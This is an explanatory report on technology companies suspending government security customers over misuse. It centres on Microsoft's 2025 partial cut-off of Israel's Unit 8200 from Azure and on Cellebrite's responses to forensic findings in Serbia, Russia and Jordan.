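# When technology providers have suspended military or security customers over misuse

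## What it means to cut off a government customer

Armed forces, intelligence services and police buy much of their technology from private companies, including cloud storage, telecom networks, tools for getting into phones and, more recently, AI models. Occasionally a supplier stops serving one of these customers because of misuse, meaning use that breaks the contract, the supplier's own rules or human rights standards it has adopted. The supplier may act on a newspaper report, outside research or its own records, but it rarely has complete information.

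A technology provider can see only part of what a government customer does with its products. In its *Statement on the issues relating to technology services in Israel and Gaza* (2025), Microsoft wrote that it has no "visibility" into software that customers run on their own servers, or into the Israeli defence ministry's work on other companies' clouds, so its reviews covered neither. A cloud company's view is also limited inside its own data centres. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, promises in its standard customer agreement not to access the data that customers store or process, except to keep the service running or to obey the law. This protects ordinary businesses from their supplier, but it also means that a supplier bound by such a promise cannot simply open a ministry's files and listen if it suspects the ministry of storing intercepted phone calls.

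Governments are also harder to cut off because their secrecy laws can prevent a supplier's local employees with security clearances from telling headquarters what they know. The Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB), a think tank, argues in *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026) that Microsoft's first internal review cleared the company partly because the best-informed staff disclosed the least. A government can also retaliate. IHRB cites the case of Anthropic, an AI developer that the US government designated a supply-chain risk after the company refused to accept contract terms on military use.

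A government customer that is cut off can go elsewhere. *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Yotam Berger, 2025) quotes Israeli press reports in which military officials said Unit 8200 had backed up its data before Microsoft cut off access. Berger, a legal scholar, expects that if such cut-offs become common, security agencies may avoid private suppliers, especially foreign ones, for sensitive work.

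### Suspension, termination, non-renewal and market exit

Suspension stops a customer's use of some or all services while the relationship can still resume, whereas termination ends the contract and the right to use the product. Under its standard agreement, AWS may suspend any portion of its services immediately on notice if it "reasonably determine[s]" that the customer is in material breach, or that the use creates a security risk or could expose AWS or anyone else to liability. To terminate for a breach, AWS must normally give the customer 30 days to fix it, but can act at once if the breach can't be fixed. It can also terminate for no stated reason on 30 days' notice, in which case the customer has another 30 days to retrieve its data, provided it has paid its bills. A customer terminated for cause has no such assurance, which would matter to an intelligence service with years of recordings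 in the cloud. A government may negotiate other terms, but Microsoft describes its relationship with the Israeli defence ministry as a standard commercial one.

Non-renewal is a quieter method, in which the supplier lets a licence run out and declines to sell another. Cellebrite (2021), an Israeli-founded company whose tools extract data from seized phones, said it stops actively supporting customers that break its terms and does not renew their licences. Waiting for the licence to expire avoids an argument over whether the supplier had the right to break the contract, but the customer may keep the product until then.

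Market exit means leaving a whole country, regardless of what each customer there has done. David Gee, Cellebrite's chief marketing officer, wrote in *Response Requested* (2026) that the company stopped all sales and services to Russia in March 2021, terminated existing licences and keeps the country permanently on its restricted list.

Companies do not always make clear whether they have suspended a customer or terminated the relationship. When Cellebrite stopped serving certain customers in Serbia, its spokesperson would not tell reporters whether the decision was temporary or permanent, or what the customer could do to return, according to TechCrunch's *Cellebrite suspends Serbia as a customer over alleged use of its technology*. If the end date and the conditions for return are unknown, a suspension is hard to tell from a termination, including for the customer.

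### What a supplier can switch off

How much a cut-off achieves depends on where the product runs. A cloud company can disable individual subscriptions remotely, and the customer immediately loses the service and any data it has not copied elsewhere. In 2025 Microsoft disabled specified storage and AI subscriptions of the Israeli defence ministry and left the rest of the relationship in place.

Software on the customer's own machines is harder for the supplier to shut off. The supplier can revoke the licence, but this stops the product only if it has to check in with the supplier or periodically needs a new key. Otherwise the supplier can only withhold updates, repairs, training and technical support, which works slowly. Gee argues that it still works, because old extraction tools soon fail on new phones, and he calls the equipment left behind in Russia ineffective. But Citizen Lab, a University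 of Toronto research group that investigates digital surveillance, reports in *Russia Breaks Into Human Rights Activist's Phone With Cellebrite* that Russian authorities kept using the tools for political repression after Cellebrite had cancelled its contracts. Both accounts can be true if the tools lost their value over years and the authorities used them in the meantime.

A telecom company's options are less precise. It can stop maintaining a network, or sell its business and leave the country, but the masts and switches stay in place and someone else runs them.

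A supplier's power to cut off a customer depends largely on decisions it makes before any misuse occurs. The US State Department made this point in voluntary guidance for exporters of surveillance technology, which the law firm Ropes & Gray summarised in *US State Department Issues Human Rights Compliance Guidance for Exporters of Surveillance* (2020). The department advised sellers to prefer cloud access to installation on the customer's premises, and licence keys that need periodic renewal to permanent ones. It also suggested removing certain capabilities before sale and conducting a new human rights review before each licence renewal.

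### Where the authority to act comes from

A supplier that wants to cut off a government can look for the authority to do so in the contract, international human rights standards and export licences.

The contract gives a supplier its most direct power to cut off a customer. It usually includes an acceptable-use policy, which lists forbidden uses and tends to be broadly worded. The AWS policy, for example, bars illegal activity and any use "to violate the rights of others", among other things. Microsoft's acceptable-use policy and AI code of conduct apply to the Israeli defence ministry as they do to any other customer, and the company reads its terms as forbidding mass surveillance of civilians. The State Department recommended more specific language, reserving sellers' right to end access, deny updates or leave the contract if they find evidence of misuse "in [their] sole discretion". Contracts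 can also limit the supplier's liability. AWS excludes liability for the unavailability of its services, so far as the law allows, which makes it much harder for a suspended customer to claim damages.

The main international standard is the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, adopted in 2011. They set out what a company should do about harm that it causes, contributes to, or is "directly linked" to through its business relationships, including relationships with state bodies (Principle 13). They are not a treaty and create no legal liability of their own.

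Principle 19 and its official commentary deal with how to respond. A company that causes a harm should stop. If it contributes to one, it should end its contribution and use its leverage over whatever harm remains. By leverage the commentary means the power to get whoever is doing the harm to change its "wrongful practices". The case of a company that is only linked to the harm is more complex, and here the commentary lists what should weigh in the decision:

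- how much leverage the company has,
- how crucial the relationship is to it,
- how severe the abuse is, and
- whether ending the relationship would itself damage human rights.

A company should use whatever leverage it has over the customer, and if it has none, it should try to gain some, for instance by offering incentives or working with others. It should "consider ending the relationship" only if that fails, and only after looking at credible assessments of the harm that leaving might do. The more severe the abuse, the faster the company needs to see change. If it stays while the abuse continues, it should be able to show that it is still trying to reduce the harm, and be ready to accept the reputational, financial or legal consequences.

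Some of this fits technology suppliers awkwardly. The commentary calls a relationship "crucial" if it provides something essential to the company's business for which no reasonable alternative source exists. The drafters seem to have had a factory's suppliers in mind, not a ministry that pays for software. Leverage is also unusual here, because a supplier that can switch off a service has plenty of it until it does so permanently, and very little afterward. This is an argument for suspension before termination, since a suspended customer can still gain something by changing its conduct or explaining itself.

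Under Principle 23, companies should treat the risk of contributing to gross human rights abuses, especially in war zones, as a matter of legal compliance, because courts in some countries can hold them or their directors liable. The commentary to Principle 17 gives the usual test for aiding and abetting in international criminal law as knowingly providing practical help that has a substantial effect on the crime. The knowledge requirement matters to a supplier deciding how closely to investigate, since ignorance is a weaker defence once its lawyers have received a detailed report of abuse.

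Export licences give the supplier's home government a role in cutting off a customer. In December 2021, after scandals over the Pegasus spyware made by Israel's NSO Group, the Israeli defence ministry tightened its rules for cyber exports. Buyers had to commit to using the technology only against terrorism and serious crime, and a buyer that broke the commitment could lose its licence and have its systems shut down, the German broadcaster DW reported in *Israel monitoring cyber exports closer* (2021). The buying state has to sign this declaration before Israel will issue the export licence, according to Israel Defense's *Israel tightens cyber export supervision, ahead of US Summit for Democracy*. A supplier can then point to a promise that the customer made to another state, which is harder to dismiss than a clause in a software licence. But the arrangement also gives a government with its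 own diplomatic interests a say in what counts as a breach.

### How sure the supplier has to be

None of these sources of authority settles how strong the evidence must be before the supplier acts, its evidentiary threshold. The possibilities form a rough ladder, from weakest to strongest:

1. Credible allegation: a source with a good record makes a specific claim that the supplier has not yet checked. Microsoft opened a formal review in August 2025 on the strength of a report in The Guardian.
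2. Technically possible: the customer had the product, and the product could do what the allegation describes. Traces on a phone may show that someone used a Cellebrite tool without identifying which customer it was, a problem that Citizen Lab (2026) raised in a letter to the company.
3. More likely than not: the evidence favours misuse over any innocent explanation. In *From Protest to Peril*, Citizen Lab attributed traces on the phones of Jordanian activists to Cellebrite's products "with high confidence", which clears this bar with room to spare on the question of whose tool it was.
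4. Confirmed by records: the supplier's own data bear out the claim. Microsoft's inquiry found evidence of the Israeli ministry's use of cloud storage in the Netherlands, according to its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, and this supported elements of the newspaper's account.
5. Admitted or found by a court: a Russian official document confirms that the authorities used Cellebrite to extract data for the prosecution of the activist Andrey Pivovarov.

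The Russian example also shows a limit of the ladder, which measures how sure the supplier can be about what the customer did, not whether it was misuse. A government may freely admit to searching an activist's phone because it regards the search as lawful. The supplier then has strong evidence of the act but must still judge the customer's laws, which is probably the judgement it least wants to make.

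A supplier can set different standards of proof for different restrictions. The State Department advised sellers to disable a product remotely, or limit upgrades and support, as soon as they receive a "credible and significant" complaint, and to keep the restriction until the investigation ends. For revoking usage rights, it referred to "substantiated" misuse. Under this approach, steps that are easy to reverse require less proof. However, a police force or army that is wrongly suspended may lose a tool during an emergency, and restoring the service a month later does not undo the harm.

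Companies seldom say which threshold they apply. AWS's "reasonably determine" requires reasonable grounds but no particular degree of certainty. Microsoft's final summary of its inquiry names no standard of proof. Cellebrite, explaining its decision on Serbia, said that it had investigated each claim and found it "appropriate" to stop the use of its products. In February 2026, when a reporter asked why Cellebrite was treating a newer set of findings differently, its spokesperson replied that "high confidence is not direct evidence", according to TechCrunch's *Cellebrite cut off Serbia citing abuse of its phone unlocking tools*. The reply implies that Cellebrite's threshold is above the third rung, at least in that case, but doesn't explain what would count as direct evidence.

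Citizen Lab had asked in its letter how Cellebrite investigates customers after reports of abuse, what criteria it uses, and how many customers it has sanctioned. It also proposed that the tool leave a watermark unique to each customer in a phone's logs, so that investigators could tell which customer had used the tool. Cellebrite's public relations firm had earlier said that the company does not comment on specifics as a matter of policy. Citizen Lab considers that policy incompatible with the Guiding Principles. Principle 21 supports this view, since under it companies should provide enough information for outsiders to judge the response to a particular harm, subject to legitimate commercial confidentiality.

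### Misuse, market policy and government orders

Suppliers also drop state customers for reasons that require no finding about the customer's conduct, such as a general policy against a market. A compliance officer only has to check a list to apply such a policy. Gee writes that Cellebrite does not deal with countries under US, EU, British or Israeli sanctions, or with those blacklisted by the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering.

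A supplier may also cut off a customer because a government tells it to. AWS's customer agreement lets it terminate a customer immediately to comply with the law or with "requests of governmental entities". A request is enough for termination, but AWS may hand over a customer's data only when the law or a binding order requires it. A supplier that obeys a government order doesn't need its own evidence of misuse, and the government faces most of the political consequences.

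Unlike a supplier complying with sanctions, one deciding whether to cut off a government for misuse has to judge for itself what that government did. The accused government is often on good terms with the supplier's own, so a supplier's record of obeying sanctions is a poor guide to how it will treat an ally accused of misuse. It can also be hard for outsiders to tell whether a supplier left over sanctions or misuse. Gee's email, for example, gives the date Cellebrite left Russia but not the reason.

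## Press reports checked against company records: Microsoft and Israel's Unit 8200

Microsoft investigated the Israeli defence ministry's use of its products twice in 2025 and reached different conclusions. Its first review, published in May, found no breach of the company's terms. The second began in August after a newspaper investigation, and by late September Microsoft had cut off part of the ministry's cloud storage and AI services. Davies and Abraham (2025), reporting for The Guardian in *Israel/OPT*, described this as the first known case of a US technology company withdrawing services from the Israeli military since the start of the Gaza war.

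### The first review

In February 2025 the Associated Press (AP) reported that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft products had risen steeply after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. AP recalled in a later story, carried by the Manila Bulletin (2025), that internal Microsoft data tied several subscriptions on Azure, the company's cloud platform, to Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit. AP also reported that the military used Azure to compile phone calls and texts gathered through mass surveillance. The military transcribed and translated this material, then cross-checked it with its own AI systems for targeting airstrikes.

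Some Microsoft employees were already protesting against the company's Israeli contracts. Microsoft fired two of them after they protested at its 50th-anniversary event in April. eWeek's *Was Microsoft Tech Used to Harm People in Gaza?* reports that management received a letter from the campaign group No Azure for Apartheid, signed by 1,515 employees, hours before the review came out.

On 15 May Microsoft (2025) announced the result. Its own staff and an unnamed outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees and assessed documents. They found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to target or harm people in Gaza, or that the ministry had broken the terms of service or the AI code of conduct. Microsoft disclosed that it had given the Israeli government special emergency support in the weeks after 7 October to help rescue hostages, approving some requests and refusing others.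 It also said that militaries typically run surveillance on their own software or on products from defence contractors, and that it had not supplied any such software to the ministry.

Three months after this review, reporters described recordings that were stored in Azure, in Microsoft's own data centres. Microsoft had admitted that it could not see into the ministry's own servers or other companies' clouds, but those blind spots do not explain why the review missed these recordings.

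### The August investigation

On 6 August The Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call published a much more detailed account. Their reporters had interviewed 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence, and The Guardian had obtained internal Microsoft documents. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* traces the arrangement to a meeting in late 2021, where Yossi Sariel, then head of Unit 8200, won the support of Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, for a customised, segregated area within Azure. Until then the unit could store the calls of tens of thousands of Palestinians it classed as suspects. With Azure it began to store the calls of millions of people in Gaza and the West Bank, and sources summed up the goal as "a million calls an hour".

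The leaked documents suggested that by July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, with smaller amounts in Ireland and Israel. The reporters converted that disk space to roughly 200 million hours of audio, but acknowledged that they could not tell how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200, since dozens of army units had bought cloud services from Microsoft. *Microsoft cuts off Israel’s Unit 8200 from cloud services after surveillance revelations*, an article on the Israeli business site CTech, put the intercepted calls alone at about 8,000 terabytes, citing The Guardian.

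Three intelligence sources told the reporters that the army had used the recordings to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza. An officer who had recently served in the West Bank said that when the army wanted to arrest someone but lacked a good enough reason, it looked for an excuse in the archive. Several sources defended the project, saying it had saved Israeli lives by exposing planned attacks. If they were right, a supplier that cut off the system by mistake could get people killed.

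Microsoft replied that it had never been aware of anyone using its services to surveil civilians or collect their phone conversations. It described its work with Unit 8200 as cybersecurity and said that Nadella had attended only ten minutes of the 2021 meeting. After publication, the Israeli military went further and denied that it was working, or had worked, with Microsoft on storing or processing data, a claim Microsoft could check against its own invoices.

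### What the company's records could confirm

Nine days after the article appeared, Microsoft announced a formal review, explaining that The Guardian had made "additional and precise allegations". The company promised to publish the factual findings and hired the law firm Covington & Burling, which brought in a technical consultancy.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, described the method to employees on 25 September in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*. Reviewers had examined the company's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. Nobody had opened the ministry's files, and Microsoft later confirmed that Covington and its consultants had also been barred from doing so throughout.

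A cloud provider can still check a news story against such records, because it charges for the volume of data a customer stores and knows which data centre holds the data and which other services the customer buys. If the reporters were right, the ministry's accounts should have shown heavy storage use in the Netherlands. Smith wrote that the review had found evidence that the ministry stored data there and used AI services, and that this supported "elements of" The Guardian's reporting. The evidence is also hard to reconcile with the military's denial.

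A reviewer could learn more about the purpose from emails and messages. One intelligence source told the reporters that the unit had told Microsoft's Israeli executives that it was out of server space and that the files were audio. If an executive passed that on in writing, a reviewer could have found it without opening any recordings. Microsoft has not disclosed whether it found any such message, how many terabytes the ministry stored, or which AI services the ministry used.

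A storage bill does not show what the customer is storing. Besides any recorded calls, armies store large amounts of drone footage, maps and backups. Even a bill that matched the leaked figure exactly would not show whether the files were phone calls, whose calls they were, or whether the unit had recorded a whole population or a long list of suspects. That last distinction decides whether the customer broke Microsoft's terms, which prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. Business records are even less useful for checking the alleged airstrikes, because they do not show what an officer did after listening to a call.

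The Guardian's sources supplied much of what Microsoft's records lacked. Smith thanked the newspaper and acknowledged that some of its sources outside Microsoft "had information we could not access" because of the company's privacy commitments to customers. Microsoft's own data confirmed the storage and the AI services, but the evidence that the files were the intercepted calls of ordinary Palestinians was weaker and seems to have come largely from what intelligence officers told journalists.

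Smith was correspondingly careful not to name Unit 8200 or say that the ministry had broken its contract. He presented the cut-off as a step toward "ensuring our services are not used for mass surveillance of civilians". Microsoft may have been blunter in private. People familiar with the matter told Davies and Abraham that the company had informed Israeli officials that Unit 8200 had violated Microsoft's terms of service, but a document the two reporters saw contains only the milder statement about "elements of" the reporting.

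### Notice to the ministry and the partial cut-off

A senior Microsoft executive notified the defence ministry in the week before the public announcement, according to Davies and Abraham. The executive wrote that the company would disable the services supporting the Unit 8200 surveillance project and suspend the unit's use of some AI products. Smith made the decision public in his message to staff on 25 September, 41 days after the review opened and while it was still under way.

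Microsoft discussed the decision with the ministry's representatives and invited them to provide information showing that the ministry had used the disabled services in line with the terms. By Microsoft's account, it had already made the decision by then, so the ministry seems to have had a right to object only afterward. Microsoft has not reported what, if anything, the ministry supplied.

This procedure partly made up for the weak evidence. The ministry knew what it was storing and Microsoft did not, so it was reasonable to ask the ministry to explain. But intelligence agencies have reasons to keep quiet even when they have done nothing wrong, so silence from Unit 8200 would have proved little about the recordings.

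The cut-off was narrow, though Microsoft has never published the list of subscriptions it disabled. Smith told staff that the company's work protecting Israel's cybersecurity would continue. In June 2026 Microsoft was still providing the ministry with software, professional services, Azure cloud services and AI services, including language translation, which AP had described as a step in processing intercepted calls. Microsoft has not explained how it keeps the unit from doing similar work through another part of the military that still has a subscription.

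Press reports mostly called the measure a termination, while Microsoft's June summary refers to a "suspension decision". The company has not announced an end date or conditions for restoring the unit's access to the services.

### Why the second review ended differently

The two reviews addressed different allegations. In May the company was responding mainly to the charge that the military had used Microsoft technology to target or harm people. A cloud company can rarely settle that charge, because it would need to know what soldiers did with the information. The August article instead alleged that a customer was keeping a particular kind of material in a particular Microsoft data centre.

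Microsoft also described its rules differently in May and August. In May it said they forbade uses that harm people or affect them in ways the law prohibits. By August it was citing a ban on mass surveillance of civilians, which Smith said had been a principle for more than two decades. Yet AP had reported in February that the military used Azure for material from mass surveillance, and the May review still cleared the ministry of breaking any of the terms. The first reviewers either did not pursue AP's claim very far or found nothing to support it.

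The reviewers might have found more with better leads. A reviewer who knows the unit, the country and the approximate volume of data can go straight to the relevant accounts and the people who managed them. If the only lead is that an army's cloud use has increased, the reviewer has to search a large customer's records for something suspicious, and heavy use by an army in wartime is not suspicious in itself.

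Smith was right that outsiders had information Microsoft could not reach, but the reporters also relied on Microsoft's own documents. According to +972 Magazine, these recorded daily contact between the company's engineers and the unit, and included an estimate that the partnership would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. The unit had also told Microsoft that it intended to move up to 70 percent of its data to Azure, including secret and top secret material. This should have prompted Microsoft to ask what Unit 8200 was storing, though it does not prove mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft could have read these documents in May without opening any customer's files.

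Microsoft's Israeli staff may not have volunteered what they knew about the project. IHRB writes that some Microsoft engineers apparently knew the data included raw intelligence. Some of those who worked on the project had served in Unit 8200. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* (2026), the Guardian later reported that the inquiry had looked into whether Israeli employees felt their loyalties were divided between Microsoft and the military.

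IHRB credits external journalism and the legal review that followed for Microsoft's change of course, and discounts criticism and whistle-blowing by staff. The order of events mostly supports this. The review prompted by months of protest cleared the ministry, but a single article led to a new inquiry within nine days. But the leaked documents and some of the reporters' 11 sources came from Microsoft. Employees whose petitions to management failed may have had considerable influence by talking to the press.

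Protest probably also made it harder for Microsoft to clear itself a second time. In July 2025 a group of 60 investors with $80 million in shares asked Microsoft to review how it monitors customers who misuse its AI. In late August demonstrators occupied Smith's office. *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?*, an article on the Israeli news site Ynet, describes a company "pushed into a corner" by The Guardian's report after it had tried to make do with a preliminary review. Ynet also writes that storing such data in Europe exposed Microsoft to lawsuits and regulatory fines. These pressures don't show whether the allegation was true, but they help to explain why Microsoft investigated it properly the second time.

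### The data leaves before the cut-off

Davies and Abraham reported that Unit 8200 appeared to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August article. Intelligence sources told them that the unit planned to transfer the data to AWS. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to their request for comment. If the sources were right, Unit 8200 had already moved the recordings when Microsoft disabled the subscriptions seven weeks after publication.

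A senior Israeli defence source told The Jerusalem Post that the cut-off was not harming military operations. The defence ministry said that it had acted "through all required methods" to prevent harm, according to All Israel News' *IDF says it preempted Microsoft ban on Intelligence unit’s cloud access*. Israeli officials have a strong incentive to say this whether or not it is true. An opinion article from a Jerusalem think tank, the Israel Democracy Institute's *Microsoft's Kill Switch Over Israel's National Security*, asserts that the decision had already affected signals intelligence and warns that it could affect the battlefield next. The effect on surveillance remains unknown because there is no independent measure of the unit's work before and after. A unit with a copy of its data and another cloud to store it in could presumably resume.

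In December 2025 the campaign group Ekō filed a complaint about the transfer with Ireland's Data Protection Commission, Microsoft's lead data regulator in the EU, and asked it to investigate. Citing whistleblowers, Ekō alleged that Microsoft itself had "rapidly offloaded" vast quantities of surveillance data after The Guardian's investigation. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Helped Israel Hide Illegal Tracking, Activists Say* (2025) describes this as an allegation by employees that the company helped remove evidence of surveillance from Europe. According to Al-Monitor's *Microsoft faces complaint in EU over Israeli surveillance data* (2025), Microsoft replied that customers own their data, that this customer had chosen to transfer its data in August, and that the transfer "in no way impeded" Microsoft's inquiry. The commission said it was assessing the complaint.

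Microsoft's last point is plausible because its inquiry used its own invoices and emails, which stayed where they were, and it did not intend to read the recordings. A regulator or court that wanted to examine the recordings would find it harder once they had left Europe. If a supplier gives a suspected customer time to leave, other investigators may lose evidence they need, even though the supplier keeps all it needs for its own decision.

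### The shake-up at Microsoft Israel

In May 2026 Microsoft announced that Alon Haimovich, the general manager of its Israeli sales subsidiary, would step down at the end of the month. The announcement, quoted in The National (2026), praised the subsidiary's growth under him. The National also reports that No Azure for Apartheid accused Microsoft of trying to sweep its actions under the rug. According to ArcaMax, the only reason either Haimovich or Microsoft gave for his departure was a new professional path in technology and AI.

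The Israeli press linked Haimovich's departure to an investigation into the subsidiary's dealings with the defence ministry. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reports that investigators from headquarters had arrived several weeks earlier to examine the sales team responsible for the ministry, and that they questioned whether local management had been fully open about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. Several managers in the subsidiary's governance department left too. According to Globes, the inquiry had spread from Unit 8200 to other units, and Microsoft had temporarily put the subsidiary under its French branch. Company sources denied the French arrangement to Ynet, but Ynet also reported that Haimovich left because of the investigation. In August Microsoft hired his successor, Nati Amsterdam, from the chipmaker Nvidia.

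The ministry meanwhile reduced its dependence on Microsoft. Globes cites estimates that defence computing units had moved a significant part of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google, which hold the Israeli government's main cloud contract, leaving Microsoft mainly with simple products such as desktop software. The ministry's contract with Microsoft was due for renewal at the end of 2026, and both sides reportedly wanted to continue on a smaller scale. Microsoft seems to have lost considerably more of the ministry's business than the few subscriptions it had cut off.

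### The reforms of June 2026

Microsoft declared the inquiry complete on 4 June 2026. Covington had continued its work after the September announcement, and Microsoft reported that the factual findings had not changed. It promised five reforms, based partly on the law firm's suggestions:

1. Improve the human rights review that it carries out before signing contracts for national security work.
2. Re-examine how it oversees employees who hold security clearances from governments outside the United States.
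3. Review its acceptable-use and national security policies periodically, and how they apply when a project grows or political circumstances change. This includes reconsidering what should trigger closer checks in conflict zones.
4. Give employees more guidance on how the policies work in practice and when to refer a question upward.
5. Let employees report concerns about how customers or colleagues use its technology through a new channel called Trusted Technology Review, anonymously if they wish.

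The second and fifth reforms most directly address the problem in the first review, when people inside the company apparently knew things that headquarters did not. Their reach is limited because Microsoft also promised to keep obeying every country's clearance laws, which may prohibit even an anonymous report. The third reform would have been useful after October 2023, when the army's interest in storing calls from Gaza grew along with the war, which no one reviewing a contract in 2021 could have anticipated.

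Microsoft did not commit to a standard of proof for future cases, a right to audit government customers, or a deadline for acting on a credible report. It also did not promise to publish the findings of later investigations.

### The objections and the privacy argument

Human rights groups welcomed the September decision but thought it too narrow. In a letter the day after the announcement, six organisations, including Amnesty International and Access Now, urged Microsoft to re-examine all its contracts with Israeli authorities. They wanted the company to suspend any service that contributed to abuses and to end the relationship if it found that one had, according to Human Rights Watch's *Israel/Palestine* (2025). Human Rights Watch, one of the six, also complained that Microsoft had not disclosed whether it had done the stricter checks the UN Guiding Principles call for in conflict zones.

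Berger asks whether Microsoft, if it objected to the surveillance programme itself, should also worry about the government's use of Word, Excel or Windows. An analyst who types up an intercepted call in Word is using a Microsoft product for the same programme. One could answer that the cloud archive was essential because, according to the sources, the military's own servers could not hold it, whereas any word processor could replace Word. Microsoft has not offered this or any other test, so the ministry cannot easily predict which of its remaining Microsoft services are at risk.

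Critics also object to how little Microsoft has published. In August 2025 it promised to share the factual findings. Ten months later it released its own summary of Covington's work, with two sentences on the evidence against the ministry. The Decoder notes that the summary leaves out the departures from Microsoft Israel, and that nobody examined what data the military had stored or how it used that data. Outsiders therefore can't tell which parts of The Guardian's account Microsoft confirmed, which it couldn't check, and whether it found any to be wrong. The ministry also has reason to complain, since a vague finding is hard to rebut.

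Microsoft responds to the charge that it never looked at the data by saying that all its customers are entitled to privacy, including this one. Smith presented the rule against opening customer content as a principle equal to the ban on mass surveillance, and added that it has business value because customers need to trust the service. A good argument for the rule is that hospitals, newspapers and human rights groups also keep files in Azure. If a press report were enough for Microsoft to read a ministry's data, a hostile government could demand the same treatment for a group it accused of terrorism.

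However, the files were reportedly other people's phone calls. The rule that protected the ministry's privacy also prevented anyone from checking whether the ministry was violating the privacy of millions of Palestinians, who had no contract with Microsoft and no say in the matter. The argument also justifies only leaving the content unread. Microsoft could have released the storage volumes, dates and names of the AI services without opening a file, although it might have had to argue with the ministry about confidentiality.

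Technical logs fall between invoices and recordings as evidence, because they can reveal what a system does without exposing the personal files inside it. On 7 December 2026, Ekō and a Dutch group, the Rights Forum, asked the Dutch data protection authority to investigate Microsoft's hosting of Al Munasseq, an Israeli military app through which Palestinians apply for permits to travel, work or get medical care. The groups relied on internal records from whistleblowers, which Amnesty International's Security Lab reviewed. Novara Media's *Microsoft Hosts Israeli App Used to Enforce Apartheid Against Palestinians* (2026) reports that a technologist at the lab concluded that Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands process requests for app functions including monitoring and authentication. The records include technical logs, according to Anadolu's *Rights groups accuse Microsoft of facilitating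 Israeli ‘apartheid’ via military permit app*. Smith's list of the sources for the 2025 review ends with "among other records", so it is unclear whether the reviewers used anything similar.

The defence ministry unit that runs Al Munasseq calls the app "entirely voluntary" and says Palestinians can get the same services in other ways. Microsoft said it took the allegations seriously, would investigate them and would answer regulators' questions. Its shareholders had rejected a proposal on its human rights checks in December 2025 and were due to vote on the subject again the day after the complaint.

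## Evidence from outside investigators: Cellebrite and Hacking Team

Microsoft could check a newspaper's claims against invoices and emails. A company that sells tools for getting into phones usually has less evidence, because the police run the tools on their own premises and keep what they extract. Cellebrite says it neither holds nor has access to its customers' data. Much of the best evidence of misuse has come from victims' phones, which researchers examined after the police returned them.

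Suppliers have responded to this evidence inconsistently. Cellebrite stopped serving some Serbian customers in February 2025, after Amnesty International published forensic findings, but a year later it dismissed similar findings from Jordan and Kenya. Hacking Team, an Italian company, sold governments spyware, software that secretly takes data from a phone or computer. It publicly questioned research that traced attacks to its customers, but emails leaked in July 2015 showed that its managers privately took the research seriously.

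### How a laboratory gets from a phone to an agency

An extraction tool has to connect to the phone, and the phone keeps records of the connection. iPhones log an identifier for each computer they pair with. Android phones log the apps that someone installs and deletes, and crash reports can preserve the names of the programs that were running.

Researchers link a trace on a phone to a manufacturer by finding the same name or number in software they know the manufacturer made. In its work on Jordan, Citizen Lab matched iPhone pairing identifiers and the name of a briefly installed Android app to program files on VirusTotal, a malware repository. The files carried Cellebrite's digital signature, which could hardly be forged without the company's private key, so the link to the product is very strong. A crash report on one Jordanian iPhone also contained the label "com.cellebrite.bruteforce",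 which includes the company's name.

Investigators then link the product to a state by using seizure records and the owner's account to establish when the police had the phone. Someone has to plug the phone in to use the tool, so if the traces date from that period, the police either used the tool or let someone else use it. In one Jordanian case, the phone had also joined two Wi-Fi networks at the location of the police Cybercrime Unit in Amman.

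Identifying the agency that held the licence is harder. Citizen Lab found the same pairing identifier on phones from Jordan and on the iPhone of the Russian activist Andrey Pivovarov, so the identifier shows which product was used but not who bought it. Several agencies in a country may own the tool, and one may unlock phones for another. The supplier knows which agencies it has sold to and could probably narrow this down quickly.

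When spyware arrives over the internet, researchers can't identify the attacker by who held the phone. Instead, they trace the servers that control the software and look for email addresses or computers that the attacker has used before. This often points to a government but leaves unclear which agency was responsible. Even when the attribution is strong, researchers can't tell from a phone's logs whether a judge approved the search or whether the approval met human rights standards.

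### Amnesty's findings in Serbia

In February 2024 Serbian police stopped Slaviša Milanov, an independent journalist, and took him to a station, supposedly to test him for alcohol. He left his phone, switched off, at the reception desk while plain-clothes officers questioned him about his work. Nobody asked for his passcode or told him they wanted to search the phone. When he got it back, its data and Wi-Fi were turned off, and he asked Amnesty's Security Lab to examine it.

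Amnesty International's *A Digital Prison*, published on 16 December 2024, reports the lab's finding that someone had unlocked the phone with a product from Cellebrite's UFED line of extraction tools and then installed a previously unknown spyware program, which Amnesty named NoviSpy. It could copy private data and turn on the microphone or camera. The accompanying press release, *Serbia*, describes similar evidence on the phone of Nikola Ristić, an environmental activist. In October 2024 an activist from the organisation Krokodil went to the offices of BIA, Serbia's security and intelligence agency, to give information about an attack on the group. NoviSpy appeared on the activist's phone during the meeting.

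The lab examined the phones of two dozen activists and journalists in all, and attributed NoviSpy to BIA "with high confidence". Every sample it recovered communicated with servers in Serbia, and one connected directly to BIA's range of internet addresses. Amnesty International confirmed that the agency's public website is in the same range. The spyware's settings also pointed to a particular BIA employee, whom earlier evidence had linked to Serbia's attempts to buy spyware from Hacking Team.

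Amnesty asked Etienne Maynier, a digital security specialist at Human Rights Watch, to review a draft. He judged the method sound and the findings credible, though he did not see the original phone data. Google's researchers provided stronger evidence when they used Amnesty's logs to identify a previously unknown flaw in Qualcomm's phone chips that the Cellebrite tool had exploited. Qualcomm released a fix in October 2024. Faulty logs would probably not have led the researchers to a real flaw.

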